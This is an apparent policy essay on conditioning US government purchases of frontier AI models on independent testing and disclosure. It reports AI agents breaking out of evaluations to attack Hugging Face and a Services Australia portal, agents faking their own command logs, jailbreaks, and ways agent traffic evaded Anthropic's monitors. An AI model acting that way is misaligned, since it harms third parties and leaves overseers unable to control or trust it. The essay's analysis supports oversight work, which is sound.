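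Limits on a model's tools and access can reduce what the reviewer has to prove about the model itself. A model that can only read documents and draft replies cannot plant code in somebody else's software, whatever its tendencies. The reviewer can then concentrate on whether the limits work, and computer security specialists know how to test that. They would have to run the tests with capable models, which can break out of restricted environments. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of one of the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

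Incidents reveal situations that test designers have overlooked. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times that July with several models and live internet access. It found that in 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and Sol took the other two. The instructions had named the networks the agents could attack, but according to OpenAI's account, nobody had told the agents what they could and couldn't do on the open internet. AISI considered that a possible cause. The incident is therefore evidence about how to instruct agents as well as how often they misbehave.

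A department could collect its own evidence through a limited trial. If 600 employees each gave a model ten tasks a day, they would test it on 30,000 real tasks in a working week. The UK government ran a smaller trial in 2026, when it let its teams try using frontier models to defend government software. But a trial like this can measure only failures that somebody notices and whose harm the department can tolerate.

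A safety case combines such evidence into what AISI defines as a structured argument that a system is safe within a particular training or deployment context. For a model that answers questions about benefits, a developer might claim that the model will not reveal one person's records to another. The developer would argue that the model can open only the caller's file and cannot send data elsewhere, supporting each step with access logs and the results of attempted break-ins. A reviewer could then challenge the weakest step instead of giving a general opinion of the model.

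In 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out cyber attacks. A developer could not honestly use it for Astra now. The developer would instead have to rely on safeguards and restricted access, which need more evidence and are easier to undo.

Safety cases can also end up justifying what somebody has already decided. After a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. Many of those involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. An independent reviewer is useful mainly because it has less reason to assume that a system is safe.

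The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, calls the wider problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on thin evidence may impose measures that don't work or do harm, but AI may cause harm while they wait for better evidence. A finding condition puts the burden of proof on the supporters of deployment, because the money stays frozen if the evidence is weak. That is sensible where a mistake would be hard to reverse, but it can also delay a model that would help defend a network that attackers are already probing with similar models. A limited deployment that expires unless the reviewer renews it often makes more sense than a general approval or a complete freeze.

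### Standards a reviewer could apply

The following examples use invented limits:

| Standard | Can a reviewer apply it now? |
|---|---|
| The model makes no more serious errors than the current system on the same sample of the department's cases | Yes, if the errors are common enough to count |
| The model takes a listed forbidden action in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the department's tasks | Yes, with about 30,000 clean and varied trials, though only for the conditions tested |
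| The model cannot reach any computer outside a stated list | Yes, by trying to break the restriction with capable models and human experts |
| A skilled independent team cannot find a universal jailbreak in 200 hours | Yes, but the result needs frequent renewal |
| The model scores below a stated limit on a dangerous-capability test | Partly; a high score can justify refusal, but a low one may reflect a weak set-up |
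| The model cannot help anyone carry out a serious cyber attack | No; the evidence already contradicts it for the leading models |
| The chance that the model will cause a catastrophe is below one in a million | No; nobody has a reliable way to calculate it |
| The model is safe, trustworthy or aligned with human values | No; there is no agreed test |

The measurable standards still require choices that scientists can't make alone, such as which actions to forbid and how many errors to tolerate. Congress could make these choices itself or tell the department to make and publish them before testing starts. In the cargo portal case, the department that wanted the equipment decided what counted as a significant improvement, and its testers let manufacturers practise on most of the test materials. A reviewer of an AI model would need to keep some test tasks secret from the developer and run them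 on the version the department intends to use.

A certification should be worded so that a test result could contradict it. "Undergone rigorous testing" fails this standard, because a Secretary could certify it after either Astra's 29.2 per cent result or 30,000 clean trials.

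## What developers would have to disclose

A department can test the model it plans to buy, but the company that built the model holds much of the evidence about it. Outside testers usually send the model tasks and read its answers through a connection like the one customers use. They could not have learned this way how OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face in July, because those agents ran on internal models in an internal test. A reviewer advising on a finding condition would need other material, which the developer has reasons to withhold.

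### Beyond the public model

| Material | What it could reveal | Why a developer may object |
|---|---|---|
| The model without its safeguards | What someone could do with it after getting past them | A thief could do the same things |
| Training and test records, including saved copies of the unfinished model | Whether training rewarded cheating, and how many versions failed before one passed | They contain the company's most valuable methods |
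| Logs of internal use | What the model does with wide access and few restrictions | They mix safety matters with business plans and personal data |
| Incident reports | Which protections failed, and for how long | Lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity |
| Security details | Whether an agent could get out or an intruder could get in | A leak would help the intruder |

Training records matter because tests of the finished model can miss what happened during training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a stage in the training of OpenAI's o3 model during which the rate of its remarks about being tested rose from 2 per cent to more than 20 per cent. If later training teaches a model to stop making such remarks, only copies saved earlier in training will show that it made them.

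Logs matter because an accurate summary can leave out the most serious problem. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of internal traffic, but the monitors that read the models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which the agents attacked Hugging Face.

Even a reviewer with good access to a model may get that access at the wrong time. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

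Developers' worries about trade secrets and security are real, but other industries have ways of handling them. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and have read-only access to its systems. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. An AI reviewer under a similar rule might pose less risk than an engineer who can join a competitor without a waiting period. The reviewer could also give officials the full evidence and publish a shorter account, as JASON did with its warhead study.

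Liability is harder to deal with. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its own security consultant. An AI developer that invites reviewers in may create more evidence for people who later sue it than a competitor that keeps them out. Charnock and colleagues suggest non-disclosure agreements and a chance for the developer to respond to findings before publication, but concede that developers will have to accept much of this risk.

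### When silence is bad news

Perhaps good developers would disclose this information voluntarily. Two 1981 economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, showed why sellers might reveal even unflattering facts when no law requires it.

Suppose three firms offer models to a department. Firm A's model is worth $90 million to the department, B's $60 million and C's $30 million. The department knows these three values but not which model has which, and it pays what it expects a model to be worth. Each firm can prove its model's value if it wants to.

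> All three stay silent: each receives (90 + 60 + 30) ÷ 3 = $60 million
>
> A reveals: A receives $90 million, B and C receive (60 + 30) ÷ 2 = $45 million
>
> B reveals too: B receives $60 million, C receives $30 million

A discloses because it gains $30 million by doing so. B then discloses to avoid being taken for C. C can stay silent, but by then the department knows that whoever is silent is C.

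Voluntary disclosure works only if the buyer is suspicious of missing information. In a laboratory experiment that Jin, Luca and Martin published in 2021, people who received no information did not assume the worst often enough, so those with bad news could profit by withholding it. A finding condition would help because the money stays frozen when the evidence is missing, even if the official is trusting.

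The argument also fails if the department can't check the claims. C will then say that its model is worth $90 million too, and the department will go back to paying everybody $60 million. Inspection helps, but if it rarely catches lies, the penalties have to be very large. Suppose a firm caught lying gets no contract and pays a fine. C earns $30 million by telling the truth. If it lies and has a 50 per cent chance of being caught, it can expect $45 million minus half the fine, so a fine above $30 million is enough to deter it. If the chance falls to 10 per cent, the fine has to exceed $510 million.

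A firm may also stay silent because it doesn't know the answer, and when that excuse is believable, nobody can infer much from silence. Suppose there are six firms, two of each quality, and one firm in each pair has tested its model. The tested firms with models worth $90 million and $60 million reveal their results. That leaves four silent firms, three that never tested and one that tested and got a bad result. Their models are worth $52.5 million on average, so the firm with the bad result, whose model is worth $30 million, gains $22.5 million because nobody can distinguish it from the firms that never tested.

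Finally, the department's money may be too small to matter. Suppose A also has $20 billion in private revenue, and opening its records would lose it 0.2 per cent of that, or $40 million, through lost secrets or nervous customers. That is more than the extra $30 million A earned by proving its quality, so the best firm would stay silent along with the worst. This is probably the most serious of the four problems, because frontier developers' private revenue far exceeds their federal contracts.

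### A break-in at Medicare

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test. It lacked the usual safeguards of the public models. After failing to get unpublished data from a government health institute, it hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

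| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 92 |

OpenAI apparently did not know about the break-in for the first 54 days. It found it while searching billions of past agent runs, a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. A duty to report known incidents would therefore have produced no report in June, when only a duty to search the logs could have led to one.

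The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI said it spent them "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is sensible, but the hole stayed open while OpenAI did it. Services Australia confirmed the problem and shut the portal less than six days after it had the email, so it might have done so about four weeks sooner if OpenAI had sent a rough warning in August.

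OpenAI sent its email to a mailbox for tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later. The government was then slow to tell the Prime Minister's office. One official, like OpenAI, wanted to control the news, and planned to get the company to agree not to publicize the breach "without mutual agreement".

The harm appears to have been slight. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no sign of access to patient records. OpenAI might have acted faster on a more serious breach. It did eventually report this one, which nobody in Australia seems to have noticed, but it alone decided when to do so.

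### What the Hugging Face investigators saw

OpenAI gave outsiders much more information about the Hugging Face attack. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, planned to spend two days at the company but stayed for six. They worked with roughly 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents used.

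But the team could not question the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure. About a tenth of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because runs had ended early or their software environments had reset. Some agents had also learned to fake the record of their own commands. This affected about 7 per cent of the transcripts the team reviewed, so even a complete set of logs would have been partly false.

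The team also had far too much to read. At ten seconds a message, three people working eight hours a day would need about 139 days to read the message board alone. The team gave most of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

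The work was still worth doing, because the team concluded that one of the agents' main motives was to understand how the test's scoring program worked, which nobody could have learned from the damage at Hugging Face. When the investigators found gaps, they asked for a fuller set of transcripts, and OpenAI agreed to the extra visits. A law that only required OpenAI to hand over records would not have paid for the people and computing needed to analyze them.

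### "Employee-like access"

An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access close to that of staff who do similar work. METR tried this first, at Anthropic in March 2026, when one person spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Changing one setting could make an agent's traffic appear to come from elsewhere, so the monitors skipped it. The monitors also missed work that agents handed to other agents. METR thought the first flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's systems. This is the best evidence so far that such access turns up problems other tests miss.

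In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting such evaluators permanently, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". OpenAI published its first arrangements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control.
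- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score.
- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers find faults during training.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to redact confidential information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot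 publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. Thezvi also points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that "nobody has access to internal Slack", OpenAI's messaging system. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

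The part of the terms that covers disclosing refusals and limits is better than it looks. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo Research can publicly explain the limits on its work. Readers can then treat a refusal as a bad sign, as the buyer does in the three-firm example. They couldn't do this if they didn't know what a company had withheld.

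Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

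Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for Accenture's work. The two companies already run a joint business group, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

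Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Other industries already have similar arrangements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each American nuclear plant, and slaughterhouses may not operate without a federal inspector present. But those inspectors work under laws that the plants cannot renegotiate, while OpenAI's evaluators will have to leave when their contracts end unless OpenAI agrees to renew them.

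### Evidence or summaries

The European Union has the strongest legal power to inspect a frontier developer. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models. If those aren't enough, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and their access may include the source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they refuse. But officials must keep what they learn confidential, so an American department could not count on seeing it.

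American rules mostly produce summaries:

| Rule | What it provides | Evidence or summary? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents and model access for the Commission, on demand | Evidence |
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly independent audit of compliance, and a published safety framework | Evidence for the auditor, a summary for others |
| California SB 53 | A published framework, and regular summaries of the risks of internal use | Summary |
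| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published framework and incident reports | Summary |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Optional certification by private bodies, in return for a defence against some lawsuits | Evidence for the certifier, if the developer takes part |
| California AB 1405, as introduced | A state register of AI auditors | Neither |
| White House accord | A voluntary promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Whatever the company allows |

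Illinois's audit requirement is the most useful state rule for a reviewer, because an outsider must check the company's work every year. But the developer hires the auditor, and the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, so a company that publishes a weak framework and follows it could pass.

A published framework also leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's Californian and European duties, applies to models it has released and only "in some cases" to internal ones, such as the Medicare agent.

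New York will require developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. If that rule had applied to the Medicare break-in and the 72 hours had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August. But the Californian and New York definitions mostly concern deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, so the theft of a list of file names probably would not count. Reports would go to state officials, who might not pass them on to the hacked website's owner.

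The White House accord is even looser. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that its signatories promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but no law makes them keep the promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI counts its November arrangements towards that promise. In the same week, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over internal records, which none of the four evaluators can do.

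The government gains little right to inspect a company by buying its product. GAO may examine some contractors' records, but the Supreme Court read that power narrowly in *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983). GAO had sought Merck's cost records after the government bought drugs from the company at fixed prices. The Court let GAO see what Merck had spent on making the drugs, but not on research or marketing. A department that buys an AI model off the shelf would probably face the same limit, because training records and internal logs are part of the developer's research.

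## Writing a workable condition for AI

Even if a department cannot demand a developer's records after buying its model, it can make handing them over a condition of the sale. Suppose a civilian department plans to spend $200 million on a model to draft letters to the public and maintain the department's software. The clause below is an illustration that no legislature has considered. "The Secretary" heads the purchasing department, and "the Center" is the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

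> (a) The $200,000,000 provided for a frontier AI model remains available until September 30, 2029. The Secretary may obligate $10,000,000 of it for testing, but may not use any other money in this or any other Act to buy, install or operate the model except as this section allows.
>
> (b) Within 45 days of receiving the evidence listed in (d), the Center shall test the version the Department intends to use and send its report to the Secretary and Congress on the same day.
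>
> (c) The Secretary may obligate $30,000,000 for a trial with up to 2,000 employees 14 days after sending Congress a finding that the model (1) takes an action on the Department's published list of forbidden actions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the Department's tasks, with 95 per cent confidence; (2) cannot reach any computer outside a stated list; and (3) resists a skilled independent team that spends 200 hours trying to make it take a forbidden action. The Center shall report again within 30 days after the 60th day of the trial. The Secretary may obligate the remaining $160,000,000 14 days after sending Congress a finding that the model still meets all three standards. If either finding contradicts the Center's report, the Secretary shall give reasons in writing.
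>
> (d) The developer shall give the Center the model with and without its safeguards, and any records of training, testing, internal use and incidents that bear on the three standards.
>
> (e) If a report is 30 days late, the Secretary shall have an Energy Department national laboratory do the review. A late report does not release money.
>
> (f) In an emergency that threatens life or an essential network, the Secretary may waive (c) for one stated use, for 30 days and up to $5,000,000, on notifying Congress. The Secretary may renew the waiver once, and may not waive standard (2).
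>
> (g) Each finding covers only the version tested and lapses after 12 months. The Center shall test a changed version within 15 days, and the Secretary may install it after renewing the finding. The Department may install an urgent security repair at once, and the Center shall test it afterwards.

### Choosing the parts

Subsection (a) restricts using the model as well as paying for it, because developers have offered agencies their products for a dollar or less. A clause that froze only the $200 million would let the department install one of those products without review. Running even a free model takes staff time and computing, and appropriated money pays for both, so the phrase "this or any other Act" covers its use.

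The department would sign one contract with two options, an ordinary arrangement in federal purchasing, and exercise each option only when the clause allowed. Signing for the full amount would obligate all $200 million at the start.

The Secretary makes the findings because the courts probably would not let outside scientists make them. The Center has no stake in this purchase, unlike the offices that tested the Bigeye bomb and ran the early cargo portal trials. The three standards also leave less room for interpretation than the national interest test that Bigeye had to meet. A Secretary determined to buy the model could still misread the results, but would have to put that misreading in writing and contradict published numbers.

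A developer that withholds its records never starts the 45-day clock, so it loses the sale. A developer with many private customers may prefer losing the sale to sharing its records. The department would then have to buy from a more open competitor, whose model might be less capable, and Congress should decide beforehand whether it can accept a less capable model.

Forty-five days is tight but possible. At the pace and price of the Zero Energy runs, 30,000 trials would take about 19 days and cost half of the $10 million, leaving 26 days for the containment tests, the 200-hour attack and the report. Other proposals allow similar periods. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes an executive order of June 2026 that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get it. It also describes the American AI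 Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November. That bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model and allow one 30-day extension.

The trial would exceed 30,000 tasks on its second day if each of the 2,000 employees gave the model ten tasks a day. It lasts 60 days because real work produces situations that testers didn't think of, and because people can take weeks to notice a failure, as OpenAI did with the Medicare break-in.

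The emergency waiver is narrow because a broad one would make the condition optional. It covers cases such as an attack on the department's network by criminals using a similar model. The restriction on outside computers stays in force even under the waiver, because an uncontrolled agent on other people's systems would make the emergency worse.

Evidence about one version can be useless for judging the next, as Sol's failures on Zero Energy were for judging Astra. But a full review of every update would leave the department running old software for months, so subsection (g) allows 15 days for testing a change. The contract would have to require the developer to keep the approved version available during testing. The Center should compare each version with both the previous one and the first one it tested, to catch small increases in risk that add up.

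Congress has to decide what happens if no report arrives, and both defaults are bad. Under the Gottheimer bill, a developer could deploy its model once the government missed its deadline. That protects developers from an idle agency, but it would also let through any model that an understaffed reviewer didn't get to in time. Under a clause that keeps the money frozen, as section 313 did in 2003, an administration that disliked the purchase could stop it by leaving the Center without staff. Subsection (e) keeps the money frozen but gives the work to the laboratories. An administration could also tell the laboratories to do nothing, and no wording can fully prevent that. Because the money remains available for a second year, Congress would at least have time to respond.

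### A fiscal year under the clause

Suppose Congress finishes its spending bill two months late, as it did in 2003, and the developer releases a new version of its model during the trial:

| Date | Event | Money available so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2027 | Fiscal year begins under a temporary spending law, which normally allows no new programmes | None |
| 1 December | President signs the act | $10 million |
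| 31 December | Department publishes its list of forbidden actions | $10 million |
| 15 January 2028 | Developer hands over the model and records | $10 million |
| 29 February | Center sends its first report | $10 million |
| 14 March | Trial begins | $40 million |
| 2 May | Developer releases a new version | $40 million |
| 17 May | Center finishes testing the changes, and the trial switches versions | $40 million |
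| 12 June | Center sends its second report | $40 million |
| 26 June | Department can deploy the model widely | $200 million |
| 30 September | Fiscal year ends | $200 million |

The trial begins 104 days after the President signs the act, and wide use begins after 208 days. If Congress finished on 3 February, as it did with its last spending package for fiscal 2026, wide use would begin on 29 August.

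If the first report showed one forbidden action in 30,000 runs, the model would need another 17,000 clean runs to meet the first standard, which would cost about $3 million and take 11 days. The Center would have to set the rule for adding runs before testing started, because a tester who can keep adding runs until the result looks good will eventually pass some models that ought to fail.

### Five or six new leaders

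Congress could instead order a study by the National Academies. The National Academies' *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026) reprints a Senate committee directive calling for an Academies report on research facilities within 270 days of the fiscal 2026 act. With the same deadline, a study of the $200 million model would be due on 27 August 2028. After a 14-day wait, the department could sign on 10 September, 76 days later than under the illustrative clause, and no employee would have tried the model.

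By then it would probably have lost its place at the top. The lead on the Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles by combining many tests into one score, changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives the median stay at the top as about seven weeks.

> Nine months ÷ median lead: 39 weeks ÷ 7 weeks ≈ 5.6 changes
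>
> Nine months at the average pace: 17 changes ÷ 28 months × 9 months ≈ 5.5 changes

So the leading model would change five or six times during a nine-month study. The tested model would still have uses, because a new leader may be only slightly better, and a department that wants help with its letters may not need the best model. The total improvement over the nine months matters more than the number of changes. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or 10.5 points in nine months. That is roughly the gap between OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, and its o3, released the following April. The index measures general ability, not danger, but a model that has improved that much may also be better at breaking into networks.

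Nine months is also optimistic, since the Academies' study of nuclear earth penetrators was due in six months and took about 28. Epoch counted its 17 changes over a period of that length.

Congress can combine the three main designs, as the illustrative clause partly does:

| Design | First result after signing | When the model changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off Academies study | About 270 days, if on time | Needs a new study | The tested version is old when the report arrives |
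| Standing technical body | About 90 days | Tests the change in about 15 days | Depends on yearly funding and political support |
| Staged release of money | A trial after about 104 days | The trial can switch versions | Harder to stop once employees rely on the model |

With staged release, the department will have committed at most $40 million, instead of $200 million, if the trial reveals a serious fault. But each stage gives the department another reason to continue, as four more years of construction did at Kalkar.

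The Academies are better suited to questions that change slowly, such as which actions a department should forbid and whether simulated tests predict failures in real work. Their committee on cargo portals gave its most useful advice on how to test, and much of it would have applied to a different portal. Congress could order such a study every few years without making any purchase wait for it.

### Reviewers short of money

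The Academies have less capacity for new work than they did. Spending at the National Research Council fell from $205 million in 2024 to $189 million in 2025, according to Zhang (2026), in *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding*. Spending on direct work, which includes staff pay and committee meetings, fell by 14 per cent. The council lost more than 50 federal contracts and cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000. In 2026 President Trump and other Republicans proposed ending the Academies' federal funding, alleging conflicts of interest on climate panels.

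The drop in spending is an imperfect measure of lost contracts, because the council often spends an award over several years. The Academies ran a small surplus in 2025, after raising members' dues and freezing hiring. They could still take on an AI study. But the administration pays for much of their work and has threatened to stop paying, which could make a committee nervous about opposing one of its purchases.

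The cost of a study is a smaller problem. For fiscal 2026, Congress set aside $300,000 for a small Academies project on making energy research easier to use. A full committee study commonly costs several times as much, but even $2 million would be 1 per cent of the purchase price.

Congress closed its own reviewer, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995, when a new Republican majority was looking for savings. The office cost about $22 million a year. Some members complained that its reports came too late to help with votes, and its missile defence study had taken more than two years. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could revive the office with an appropriation, but a new staff would need time to learn how to test frontier models.

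JASON nearly lost its funding in 2019, when the Pentagon declined to renew the contract through which agencies paid for its studies. NNSA kept the group going. JASON's members do much of their work together in the summer, so they would be better suited to a yearly review of test methods than to a 45-day test in January.

The Center is the most natural body to name in the clause, but it is weak. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the Center's budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The Center hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the Center's parent institute has been filling in. The Center has also stopped publishing its research. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation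 and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked the Center's staff to report to it informally. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an earlier account of a plan to move three senior officials there. Supporters think closeness to the President could bring the Center more money and influence. It could also make an unwelcome finding harder to publish, so the clause requires the report to go to Congress and the Secretary on the same day. The Center's head might not comply, because Presidents have often objected to laws that make officials report to Congress without their superiors' clearance.

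The $10 million for testing would double the Center's yearly budget. If the Center spent that much on each new leading model, about seven a year, it would need more than $70 million a year, close to what Britain spends. Updates should cost less to test than new models, but a Center of its present size could not run these tests for several departments at once.

In June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the Center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Passing it would make the Center harder to abolish, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. New York launched its own testing programme in November, with more than 80 scientists and shared use of a $500 million computing partnership. According to Engadget's *New York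 will independently test AI models*, the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it could not yet replace the Center.

### Purchasing rules and licences

The government could set one standard for all AI purchases instead of writing a new clause for each. It already does this for cloud computing through FedRAMP, a programme that checks the security of cloud services that agencies want to use. A similar rule for AI would apply to every department and every year's spending, and a developer could pass one review instead of several. However, a later administration could relax a rule made by the executive branch without asking Congress.

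Some purchasing rules don't involve tests. The China FIREWALL Act, another Gottheimer bill, would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. Officials could apply it by checking where a model came from, but they wouldn't learn from that whether an American model was safe.

Purchasing rules have the same limit as funding conditions, because a developer can ignore both by giving up government customers. A licensing requirement forbids deployment without permission, whoever pays. The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which lapsed, would have created a federal review office and banned the deployment of models that posed national security risks (AGORA, 2024). The American AI Security Act comes close to a licensing requirement, since developers could generally deploy only if they followed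 the National Security Agency's recommendations.

Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would license the reviewers instead of the models. Its strictest rules would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to give a licensed private verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier would report at least every six months, and within seven days if it decided that changes to a model had invalidated an earlier favourable finding. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model, even one in internal use, if they found an "imminent catastrophic risk".

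This approach would cover private money, which a funding condition misses, and verifiers would not have to approve each release in advance. Its weakness is that verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate that risk.

### The Risk Evaluation Act

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed another approach in September 2025. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would give the Energy Department 90 days to create a testing programme for any system trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would have to join the programme and supply code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting those duties, and violators would be fined at least $1 million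 a day.

The bill would require a developer to take part in the review before deploying a model, but not to pass it. A developer could submit its model, receive a report describing serious dangers, and still release the model the next day. This resembles a delivery condition, except that the bill withholds permission instead of money. The bill would also leave a developer free to use its model internally, because it defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company.

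The bill is more useful as a way to collect evidence. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, based on the tests, and update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A legislature that doesn't yet know what standard to set could reasonably begin this way, because slow testing would delay the plan but not any release.

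Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow, and pointed out that it provided no new funding. The lack of funding is the more serious problem. The Department of Energy has expertise and computers, but staff borrowed from other work would struggle to test every large model. The minimum fine is also small compared with the biggest developers' income. Anthropic takes in $65 billion a year, or about $178 million a day, so $1 million is less than 0.6 per cent of one day's revenue, though a court could impose more.

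The bill also does not delay the ban on deployment, so for up to 90 days developers could be required to join a programme that did not yet exist. The Risky Research Review Act has a similar gap.

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse. The idea may return in another form, because Senator Blackburn's office has drafted a much broader AI bill that includes a section with headings closely matching those of the Risk Evaluation Act.

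A licence would do much more than the $200 million clause to control frontier AI, but its mistakes would also matter more. If the Center wrongly fails a model under the clause, one department buys another product, whereas the same mistake by a licensing agency would stop everyone in the country from using the model. Congress could start with purchases, where the government already has to decide what it wants, and use what the Center learns about testing to write a licence. But a model could cause serious harm through private use while the government is still learning how to test models.

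### The cost of waiting

Delay has a price even when the review goes well. Suppose the clause adds 100 days to a purchase that would save the department $300 million a year:

> Savings lost: $300 million × 100 ÷ 365 ≈ $82 million

Ignoring the cost of testing, the clause pays for itself if it lowers the chance of an $820 million disaster by ten percentage points. A reduction that large would be hard to claim for a model that only drafts letters, which an employee can read before sending, but easier to claim for an agent that can change the software behind benefit payments. Congress could therefore exempt tools that only read and draft, and apply the clause to models that can act on other systems.

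Companies could also gain influence over the reviewer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues for a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims about AI now rest on tests run by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. Under the clause, the Center receives the same public funding whether the model passes or fails. But some of its staff may hope to work for the developer one day. Requiring them to wait a year before taking such a job, as senior bank examiners must, would help, though it would make recruiting harder for a small unit that competes with the same companies for engineers.

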